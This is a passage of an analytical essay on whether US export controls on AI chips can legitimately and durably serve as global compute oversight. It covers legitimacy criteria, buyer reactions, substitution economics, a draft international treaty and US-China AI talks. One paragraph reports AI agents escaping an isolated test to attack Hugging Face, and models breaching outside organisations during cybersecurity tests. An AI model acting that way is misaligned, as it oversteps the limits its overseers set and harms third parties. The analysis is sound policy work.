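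*Minimal moral acceptability* means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence. The licence requirement easily meets this standard. Delaying a shipment of processors may be unfair to the company, but it does not violate any of these rights.

To meet the test of *comparative benefit*, an institution must provide something valuable that people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would provide much more without excessive expense or disruption in the transition. The November rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. Brazilians may be safer if it succeeds, though that depends on how they see China. The rule sets no safety standard for the AI systems that the Brazilian company or anyone else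 trains on the chips. The international schemes that Belfield, Trager and O'Keefe propose include such standards, so they would have a better claim under this test.

*Institutional integrity* requires an institution's actions to roughly match its declared goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that the IMF in the 1990s was systematically easier on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. A licensing office would fail similarly if it claimed to judge the risk of smuggling but gave its approvals to political friends. It is too early to say how the Bureau will decide applications under the new rule. Exame reports that Washington listed Brazil because its data-centre industry is growing quickly and Huawei runs cloud services there, and that Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips to China. Huawei's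 presence might well raise the risk of diversion, but Huawei is also a competitor, so a pattern of refusals in countries where it does business would be hard to interpret.

Buchanan and Keohane define accountability as requiring a standard, information about whether officials meet it, and someone who can penalise them if they do not. They stress that it also matters who holds that power, noting that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. American export officials are similarly accountable to American institutions. WilmerHale reports that the Bureau had backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and then issued the rule without it. Any dispute over this will concern what Congress has authorised, so it will give Brazil no hearing on whether the rule treats it fairly. Foreign governments may not be dealing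 with the officials who wrote the rule, since the Bureau's announcement credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Heim and colleagues suggest further safeguards for compute regulators, including advisory boards, inspectors general within the agency, and protection for whistleblowers. These could restrain officials who abuse their powers, but would not make them answerable to the Brazilian company or its government unless foreigners could use the safeguards too.

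The rule is more transparent than the individual licence. The Bureau published its text and invited comments, a procedure that Buchanan and Keohane recommend adapting for global institutions. But American law keeps most information about licence applications confidential, partly to protect trade secrets, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the Bureau treats Brazilian and Singaporean applicants alike. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Buyers will assume the worst about the car, often with good reason.

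### The overseer's own laboratories

Most companies that develop frontier AI are American, and export rules do not apply to what they do at home. The United States also hosts most of the world's AI compute. If the reason for oversight is that advanced AI can harm people in any country, oversight should include the country where most of the work happens, but export licences cover only other countries.

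Events in 2026 made the omission harder to defend. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been an isolated test. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. No export licence could have prevented either incident, because American companies were running their own systems. On 29 September President Trump and six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, the accord amounts to self-policing, and no court can enforce it. Some American states, including New York, have passed binding laws on frontier AI. But an American developer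 can ignore the accord without breaking any law, while a foreign data centre that breaks the November rule risks losing its supply of chips.

Controls on foreign data centres could reduce some dangers even if American laboratories remain free, so the lack of reciprocity does not show that the controls are useless. A defender may therefore dismiss the objection as a mere charge of hypocrisy, but the lack of reciprocity also bears on the right to impose the controls. The supplier claims authority because it says it is protecting everyone. If it exempts the largest source of the danger, others have good reason to think it is protecting its lead. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons, obliges them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The November rule contains no comparable promise about American AI.

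Belfield's plan has an answer to this objection because it begins with regulation at home. A government would first require developers on its own territory to give notice before they train a frontier system. Over time it could also require a risk assessment, and then perhaps its own approval, before training starts. It would require protection against theft, send auditors into the largest data centres, and use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a high-risk model. Companies that refused would not be allowed to gather the chips they need. After that, an international agency would harmonise national rules, and suppliers would make exports depend on them. Belfield presents this as a practical sequence and does not argue that a state must regulate its own companies before it has the right to set conditions abroad. But his sequence would meet that requirement, since suppliers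 would ask buyers to accept only what the suppliers' own developers already accept.

Belfield's plan, written in September 2024, relied partly on reporting duties in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Domestic regulation would also fail to answer the complaint that foreigners have no say. If Congress passed a strict law on frontier AI and applied it equally to Americans and foreigners, Brazilians would be under the same rules as Californians but would have had no part in making them.

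### What buyer governments have said

Governments have mostly complained about their own treatment or tried to secure supplies, without publicly questioning Washington's authority. The Diffusion Rule placed ten European Union members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. India negotiated with the United States, and a month after the rule appeared, the two countries promised in a joint statement to produce a roadmap for building large-scale American AI infrastructure in India.

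Reactions to the November 2026 rule were also restrained. Singapore's ministries for digital development and for trade, quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), said they were talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies and did not condone using Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can help American officials carry out checks there. He added that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. He therefore accepts American inspection as cooperation but denies that American rules bind the Singaporean state.

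Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says more bluntly in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, "We will comply". Malaysia has a lot at stake, because data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimates that in the worst case the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Brazil's government stressed that the rule requires permission for sales and does not forbid them. It said it could not yet judge the effect on imports, and set up a task force under two ministers to assess it.

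Buyer states' public compliance is poor evidence that they accept American oversight, because they have strong reasons to be polite. When the Bureau reviews an application, it considers how far the destination's government cooperates with the United States. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) adds that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, limits on other kinds of chips and a lower rank in the American export-control system. A government that thought the arrangement illegitimate would have good reason to keep that to itself, just as Pettit's slave has good reason not to annoy his master. If these governments comply out of interest or fear, Buchanan and Keohane would expect their support to be less stable than support based on moral reasons, because interests change and threats can lose their credibility.

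### How defenders reply

Defenders can concede many of these faults and argue that the danger is too urgent to wait for better institutions. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution that fails one or two of their criteria may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it has the means and the will to correct its faults. Whether the first two conditions hold depends on the same disputed forecasts as the claim that a universal agreement would come too late. The supplier states can help meet the third, for example by committing to a date on which emergency controls end.

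Urgency also does not establish the continuing right to oversee that defenders need to justify. A passer-by may take the car keys from a drunk driver, but this does not entitle her to decide where he drives next month. Similarly, grave danger might justify stopping one training run abroad without giving the state that stopped it a permanent right to license data centres. Defenders also need a separate argument that a state able to prevent harm has a duty to do so. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. They have in mind people who demand too much of global institutions, but the warning applies equally to a state that assigns the duty to itself.

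Another reply is that results matter more than consent. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from people taking part in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Few people vote on air-safety rules, and most accept them because aircraft rarely crash. Buchanan and Keohane partly agree, as they think global institutions are justified mainly by their benefits. But the benefits of compute oversight would be much harder to see. If a decade passed without an AI-designed pandemic, that might be because oversight worked or because nobody had tried to cause one. People who had no say in the rules would need some other way to judge them, such as seeing the evidence the overseers act on, but much of that evidence would be secret.

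The strongest reply to critics is that weak states would be worse off with no oversight at all. A poor country cannot regulate a laboratory on another continent, and it may be unable to protect its hospitals from a cyberattack using that laboratory's system. If its government rejects every overseer it did not choose, its people may get no protection. Buchanan and Keohane make a related point when they reject universal consent as a requirement. They argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting outside one.

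That argument supports some form of international oversight, but it also counts against the export licence, which a powerful state uses on its own. A weak state might still prefer American licences to no oversight. The licences could help protect it from a dangerous system whose developer relied on American chips in a third country, but not from one that an American company built in the United States.

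## The objection that export controls drive buyers to build their own chips

Many critics of export controls predict that a government will lose the power to enforce conditions on the chips it supplies, even if it has every right to set them. They argue that each refusal to supply chips, and even the fear of one, gives buyers a reason to pay for substitutes, until the supplier has little left that buyers need. *Substitution* here means replacing a controlled import with a domestic product or with one from a supplier outside the controls.

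### How a control could undermine itself

Suppose a Chinese cloud company can fill a new data centre with American chips for $100 million. Domestic chips with the same total computing power would cost it $130 million, because it would need more of them and would have to adapt its software. If both supplies were certain, it would buy American. But suppose losing access to American chips halfway through the project would cost it $200 million. A 15% chance of that loss adds $30 million to the expected cost of the American chips and wipes out their advantage. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a growing risk of a ban may lead a buyer to switch before any ban is imposed.

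The domestic chipmaker can spend part of the money from each order on research, and its engineers get practice at finding the causes of defects, which they can get only by making a lot of wafers. Programmers adapt their software to its chips, so the next customer has less work to do. The American supplier loses the sale and some of the money it would have spent on its next product. If this goes on long enough, the domestic chip becomes good enough to buy even without the threat of export controls, and an American refusal to sell no longer does much harm.

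Chinese state media approve of this process. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, a column in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, calls it a "virtuous cycle" in which demand for AI pays for research at domestic chipmakers. Its example is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which more than doubled its net profit year on year in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $258 million on research and development. But the AI boom would have brought SMIC some of this growth even without export controls.

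China's supply of Nvidia chips became less certain again in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, who had lobbied in Washington for continued sales to China, briefly lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive. Global Times' *Jensen Huang saga to speed China’s AI self-reliance* argues that a change of personnel, a hearing in Congress or a new regulation could now cut off supply overnight, so replacing foreign chips with domestic ones has become a "non-negotiable necessity". It adds that Chinese developers can get by with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did when it trained competitive models with much less computing power.

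Loosening export controls may not stop buyers from replacing imported chips, because their government can keep promoting domestic ones. American controls at first stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in China. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report, Beijing had switched to encouraging the use of domestic chips by the time President Trump agreed to the sales.

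### The economics of being hard to replace

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a large country can turn its partners' dependence on trade into political power. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) summarises his view as being that a country is more dependent the harder it would be to find other sellers and buyers if the trade stopped. By this standard the Netherlands gets more power from about 70 EUV machines a year than from much larger exports that other countries could replace.

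Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this idea into a model with one dominant supplier, which they call the hegemon. Governments first decide how to tax, subsidise or restrict their own industries. The hegemon then makes foreign firms an offer: accept its demands or lose access to what it supplies. A firm accepts only if

V − T ≥ V°,

where V is its profit with access, T is the cost of the demands, and V° is its profit without access. The most the hegemon can demand is therefore V − V°. If access is worth 100 to a firm and the firm could earn 40 without it, the hegemon can take up to 60.

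If the hegemon takes all 60, the firm ends up with 40 whether it complies or not. Its government gains nothing by making access more valuable, since the hegemon would take the increase. The government can only help the firm by raising V°, for instance by supporting a domestic alternative. In the simplest version of the model, that alternative improves as more local firms use it, so every purchase from the hegemon slows its improvement. The government's best policy is then to subsidise the domestic product and shut out the hegemon's product completely. When every government does this, the hegemon has no power left, and all of them are worse off than if nobody had been able to make threats.

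Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and their general model predicts only a tendency in the same direction. They also find that a government should leave trade alone if its policies cannot change the quality of the alternatives or the prices its firms face. The case for building a domestic industry is therefore strongest where production improves with scale, as it does in chipmaking.

The hegemon can avoid some of this loss by limiting its demands in advance. If it credibly promised to take only 10 in the example above, the firm would keep 90, and its government would have much less reason to pay for an alternative. The hegemon would gain more from a secure 10 than from demanding 60 after its customers had left. Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can help dominant states because rules that restrain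 those states reassure other countries. A hegemon may also gain by selling cheaply, which discourages other countries from building up rivals. Clayton and colleagues have Chinese manufactured goods in mind, but the case for selling American chips freely in China rests on the same reasoning.

The model's main application is to financial services, and it fits some chip controls better than others. In the model, the hegemon wants something that the buyer can give in return for access. A ban on selling advanced chips to China has no conditions that Chinese companies could meet to keep their supply. Compute oversight is closer to the model because buyers would receive chips as long as they accepted its conditions.

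### What a small rival takes away

A standard formula from trade economics shows how quickly this power can shrink. It assumes that buyers can partly replace one supplier's product with another's, and that their willingness to do so, the *elasticity of substitution* σ, is the same at all prices. If σ = 3, a 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to another's cuts relative purchases from that supplier by about 3%.

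Under this assumption, the buyer's cost P for a unit of the combined input, raised to the power 1 − σ, is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of the buyer's spending. If a supplier with share s withdraws, a fraction 1 − s of the sum is left, and so

P after ÷ P before = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

The table gives the factor by which the buyer's cost rises. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for other goods and services combined. The middle column is an illustration, not an estimate for AI chips.

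| Share of spending lost | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 367 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 3, losing a supplier with 99% of the market makes the input ten times as expensive. If rivals have already grown from 1% to 10% of the market, the loss makes it only about three times as expensive. Those nine percentage points remove about three-quarters of the extra cost the supplier could impose, and the next forty remove much less. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market can be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. The alternative provider does not gain equivalent power, because the buyer can still go back to the larger supplier.

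Two of the formula's assumptions make it too optimistic about escaping dependence on foreign chips. One is that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as buyers want at the old price. That may be roughly true for one small country, but if China lost all its foreign chips at once, domestic factories could not fill the gap for years, since Huawei's output is still only a few percent of Nvidia's. The other is that the input is a single product, when an AI chip depends on a chain of steps. If South Korea joins the controls, a Chinese processor that needs Korean memory is not an independent source. A buyer has to find a rival supplier at every controlled step, so the supplier states' power would last longest where substitution is slowest, probably in EUV lithography.

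### The companies' case, and what they stand to lose

ASML's executives have used this argument against the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, thinks the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet gave the same warning in November, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. ASML's managers know better than most how hard its machines are to copy, but they also have sales to protect. The company expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about 20% of it from China, although the bill threatens only part of its sales there. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) cites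 Dassen's estimate that a complete ban on servicing machines in China could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%.

According to the same article, two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough of ASML's older DUV machines for three years of expansion, which makes a ban on new sales less effective. But the article suggests that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would begin to lose output quality within 12 to 18 months. A ban on servicing would therefore do more immediate damage, but it would also give Chinese firms an urgent reason to learn to maintain and replace the machines themselves.

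Huang makes a similar case for Nvidia. He told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the controls, and he now calls its Chinese competitors "giants". In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*, he says it is "just a matter of time" before China has these tools, which he expects by 2030. That forecast supports the objection only if the controls brought the date forward, since otherwise selling China more chips would not have delayed it.

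The most detailed estimate of the lost revenue comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors minimal chip controls. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* uses data from the American chipmakers' trade association to estimate the effect of American firms losing all their chip sales to China. In 2024 those sales were worth about $77 billion, roughly a quarter of the firms' worldwide revenue. The firms spent 17.7% of revenue on research and development, so the loss would cut about $14 billion from their $56 billion in R&D spending in the first year.

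| Share of Chinese sales lost | Revenue lost in first year | Research spending lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion |
| 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion |
| 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% (bans on listed companies only) | $8 billion | $1 billion |

These hypothetical scenarios cover all kinds of chips, including those in cars and phones, whereas the actual controls cover far fewer products. ITIF also assumes that American firms can't find other customers for what they would have sold to China. At present they often can, as Nvidia did when its sales of one chip to China stalled. Similarly, China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+, so the forecast for 2026 implies that ASML's Chinese sales will fall by almost €2 billion while its sales elsewhere rise by more than half. A company in that position does not have to cut research. The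 argument about lost revenue would be stronger if the AI boom ended and the Chinese market became hard to replace.

ITIF's model also gives little support to the claim that controls build up Chinese competitors. Chinese firms pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales, while South Korean firms gain $21 billion and European firms $15 billion. Ten years later, Chinese firms have about 7% of the world market instead of 6%. These gains are small because ITIF divides the lost sales among other countries according to their existing shares and does not account for Chinese firms catching up faster as they gain experience. ITIF also assumes the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, which can stop companies in South Korea or Taiwan from taking over the sales. With that rule in force, Chinese firms would probably get more of the business.

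Chinese commentators have their own reasons to call the controls futile, since Beijing wants the restrictions lifted and wants Chinese companies to believe in domestic chips. *Jensen Huang saga* nevertheless concedes that American containment makes substitution harder. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, which draws on analysts outside China, predicts that the November rule will slow Chinese AI development in the near term and make domestic chips a priority rather than a back-up plan.

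### Did the controls cause the substitution?

Defenders of controls answer that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before Washington restricted AI chips. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and the following year it made semiconductors a priority in its industrial plan, Made in China 2025. On this view, the controls only deprived China of good chips while it pursued a goal it already had.

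But a government's plan does not make companies buy worse products. If Huang's figure of 95% is right, the plan had hardly changed which AI chips Chinese buyers chose by the time the controls began. The controls helped bring customers to domestic chipmakers that the state had already funded. Even without the controls, Beijing might have pushed companies to buy domestic chips once these were good enough, and its reluctance to welcome the H200 back is consistent with that.

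Defenders can also accept that controls speed up substitution but argue that delaying Chinese developers now is worth it. The Straits Times reports an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. After the November rule restricted this source, Tencent said its next generation of AI models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans. Suppose such measures set Chinese developers back by two years now but allow China to do without foreign chips in 2034 instead of 2040. Someone who expects the most dangerous period in AI to come before 2030 could reasonably accept that exchange, but anyone who wants lasting oversight should be more reluctant, because the supplier states would lose their leverage six years earlier. The two years would also do little for safety unless governments used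 them to agree on standards or set up inspections.

The chokepoints may also be more durable than critics think. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, argues that control over the inputs to a general-purpose technology tends to become entrenched. Nikon and Canon already made lithography machines and faced no export ban, yet neither brought an EUV machine to market. China can spend more than they could and has a stronger motive, but their failure suggests that a motive and a large market may not be enough.

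For compute oversight, the most relevant reply is that mild conditions should drive fewer buyers to other chips than a ban would. A Brazilian company that only has to report large training runs and keep its chips secure has little reason to pay 30% more for a worse chip. This agrees with Clayton and colleagues' result on limited demands, but that result depends on the supplier keeping its promise. Buyers will also consider the terms they expect in five years, and American rules for countries like Brazil and Malaysia have changed repeatedly since January 2025. Supplier states would need some way to bind themselves, such as a treaty or an international body that could overrule a refusal to supply. Even then, mild terms would do little to reassure China if it expected them to become a ban in a crisis.

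Most buyer states could never build their own chip industry, but those that resent American conditions could buy from Huawei instead. Global Times expects wider American controls to lead other Asian economies to diversify, which could bring Chinese chipmakers new customers. Satellite makers set a precedent when they learned to offer products without American parts. For now, though, Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

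### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the controls. Both expect China to make more and better chips, so a new Huawei processor does not settle the argument. One way to test the objection is to compare products that Beijing favoured equally but Washington restricted at different times. If Chinese buyers switched to domestic suppliers soon after each restriction, the controls probably caused the change. If they switched at the same pace for products that Washington had not restricted, industrial policy is the better explanation. Sales figures alone could mislead, because buyers often stockpile foreign products when they expect a ban. Domestic suppliers then look weaker just before the ban and stronger afterwards.

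Sales outside China would help show whether domestic orders have made Chinese chips more competitive. Companies in China may buy them because the government tells them to or because they can't get anything else. A company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that could buy either American or Chinese chips would choose Chinese ones only if their price and performance were good enough, or if it feared losing American supply. Interviews with these buyers and the prices they paid could help tell these two reasons apart.

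The claim that lost sales reduce research is easier to check. If it is true, American and Dutch companies that lose Chinese sales will spend less on research than similar companies that had few to lose. If their research budgets keep rising just as fast, other customers have replaced the Chinese ones and the lost sales are not reducing research.

The November rule may show how buyers respond to licence requirements, since it imposes them in five countries, including Brazil and Malaysia, but not in every comparable one. If companies in those five countries order more Chinese chips over the next few years than companies elsewhere, then licence requirements drive buyers away even without a ban. If they don't, the result will be hard to interpret until Huawei has enough chips to sell them.

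## The case for an agreement that includes the buyers and China

Some writers accept that a few firms control the supply of AI chips but doubt that the states where those firms are based could oversee everyone else. They value the concentrated supply chain mainly because it would let inspectors count chips. Nearly every advanced chip comes from a handful of factories, where inspectors could record each one and then follow it to a data centre, but the state where the data centre is located decides whether they may enter. On this view, lasting oversight needs the consent of the states under inspection, above all China, which makes some of its own chips and is the main centre of frontier AI development outside the United States.

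*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and several small ones can train a model together over a network, but the chips all pass through the same few suppliers. The paper adds that much of the technology for remote monitoring does not exist yet, and that inspectors with physical access can often do the monitoring instead. An exporter cannot grant that access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining export controls with production caps and a global chip registry, because restrictions that nobody can verify encourage covert evasion.

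### A treaty built on counting chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns against building AI far more capable than humans, which it expects would lead to human extinction. The treaty would halt progress toward such AI, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections.

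Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would cover runs well below the frontier, since DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Control of the chip supply does not help members choose these limits. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues picked low numbers to leave a margin of safety.

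Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that they had declared to the technical body. The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format, twice its rate in the format that Sastry and colleagues assume. If training achieves half of that, 16 chips perform

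16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the lower limit but would struggle to reach the upper one.

Suppliers' sales records would help to find only some of the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Finding the smaller sites would require the host government's police and reporting laws, and a government that wanted to hide chips could sabotage its own search. Scher and colleagues expect the US and Chinese governments to suspect each other of doing this, so the treaty also allows inspections at short notice and protects whistleblowers.

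Supplier concentration helps most with tracking new chips. Inspectors would follow each one from the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, through packaging and testing, to a declared data centre. In 2025 most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and Beijing would have to enforce this rule in Chinese factories. Including Taiwan would be difficult because China claims it and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

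Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing, using cameras, power measurements and perhaps devices on the chips themselves. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Suppliers could do little to help with this. But rival states have admitted each other's inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying large vehicles as they left. Each side put up with this because the other did too. Military data centres would be a harder case, and Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to them, which other members might find unfair.

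The treaty would answer one complaint about American export licences, since it would bind laboratories in California as strictly as those abroad. It would do less to meet the buyers' claim to a say, because Brazil, for example, would go from following rules made in Washington to following rules made jointly by Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues would encourage states to join by giving only members access to AI chips, and would accept sanctions against those that still refused. Buchanan and Keohane would regard consent obtained under that much pressure as weak evidence of legitimacy.

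### What governments could lose by waiting

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to impose anything like it and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; nobody punishes violations |
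| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases AI systems that survive without human help |

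These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but he gives reasons for them. Because a trained model is easy to copy, a government that deleted a dangerous one could not prove to a rival that no copy remained. A refusal to admit inspectors, by contrast, would end if leaders changed their minds.

Barnett finds no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. He therefore wants governments to preserve their options early by, among other things, tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, and pursuing talks between the United States and China. At a minimum, he argues, they should let chipmaking tools go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. This priority follows from his ratings. A state that refuses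 inspection today may accept it after a frightening accident, but any chip factories it has built by then will still be running.

### Withholding tools from a state whose consent is needed

Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, so a strict reading of his test would exclude most countries, including the United States. In practice, the test would mainly exclude China, whose agreement matters most. He says distrust between the major powers could make verification unacceptable, but he does not discuss whether withholding tools would add to that distrust.

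There is some evidence that China would distrust oversight based on control of the chip supply chain. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks. According to people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". These are American descriptions of Chinese motives, and China might have used the controls as an excuse. Still, a government that already suspects a trap is unlikely to be reassured if the other side keeps the chipmaking tools and asks for a list of its data centres.

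China could join the MIRI treaty, admit inspectors and still remain behind in chipmaking for as long as the treaty lasted. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but every sale of chipmaking tools would need the Council's consensus, so Washington could block any sale of tools to China. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Its chips would become outdated within a few years, but its factories could supply new ones for much longer. The treaty would also restrict research into better chip designs and manufacturing methods.

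In return, China would get limits on American AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would cede the American lead, and China, which is behind, might value a cap on American training more than it values lithography machines. The same concession makes the treaty hard for Washington to accept. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As long as American officials believe that, they have reason to refuse a treaty even if China offers full inspection.

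### China's position and the dialogue of 2026

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023. The initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. It supports talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI, and calls for AI that stays under human control and that people can monitor and trace. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat.

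This position rules out oversight by a club of suppliers but leaves room for international oversight. It is much vaguer about what China would accept at home. The initiative sets no limit on training and does not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

The United States and China have reached only modest agreements so far. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in further talks, but the Los Angeles Times reports that this changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals. In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during their trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi announced a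 regular dialogue.

The US and Chinese governments plan to "exchange views on risks and benefits", next in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to their own descriptions quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

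Even the incident channel needs much work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The announced terms do not cover limits on training, a count of chips, or inspections. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

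Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

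The Shenzhen meeting suggests that export controls do not stop China from talking about AI, or even from making promises. But a promise that nobody checks is easy to make, and it is almost no evidence of whether China would open its data centres to a government that is trying to restrict its supply of chips.

### Whether agreement could come in time

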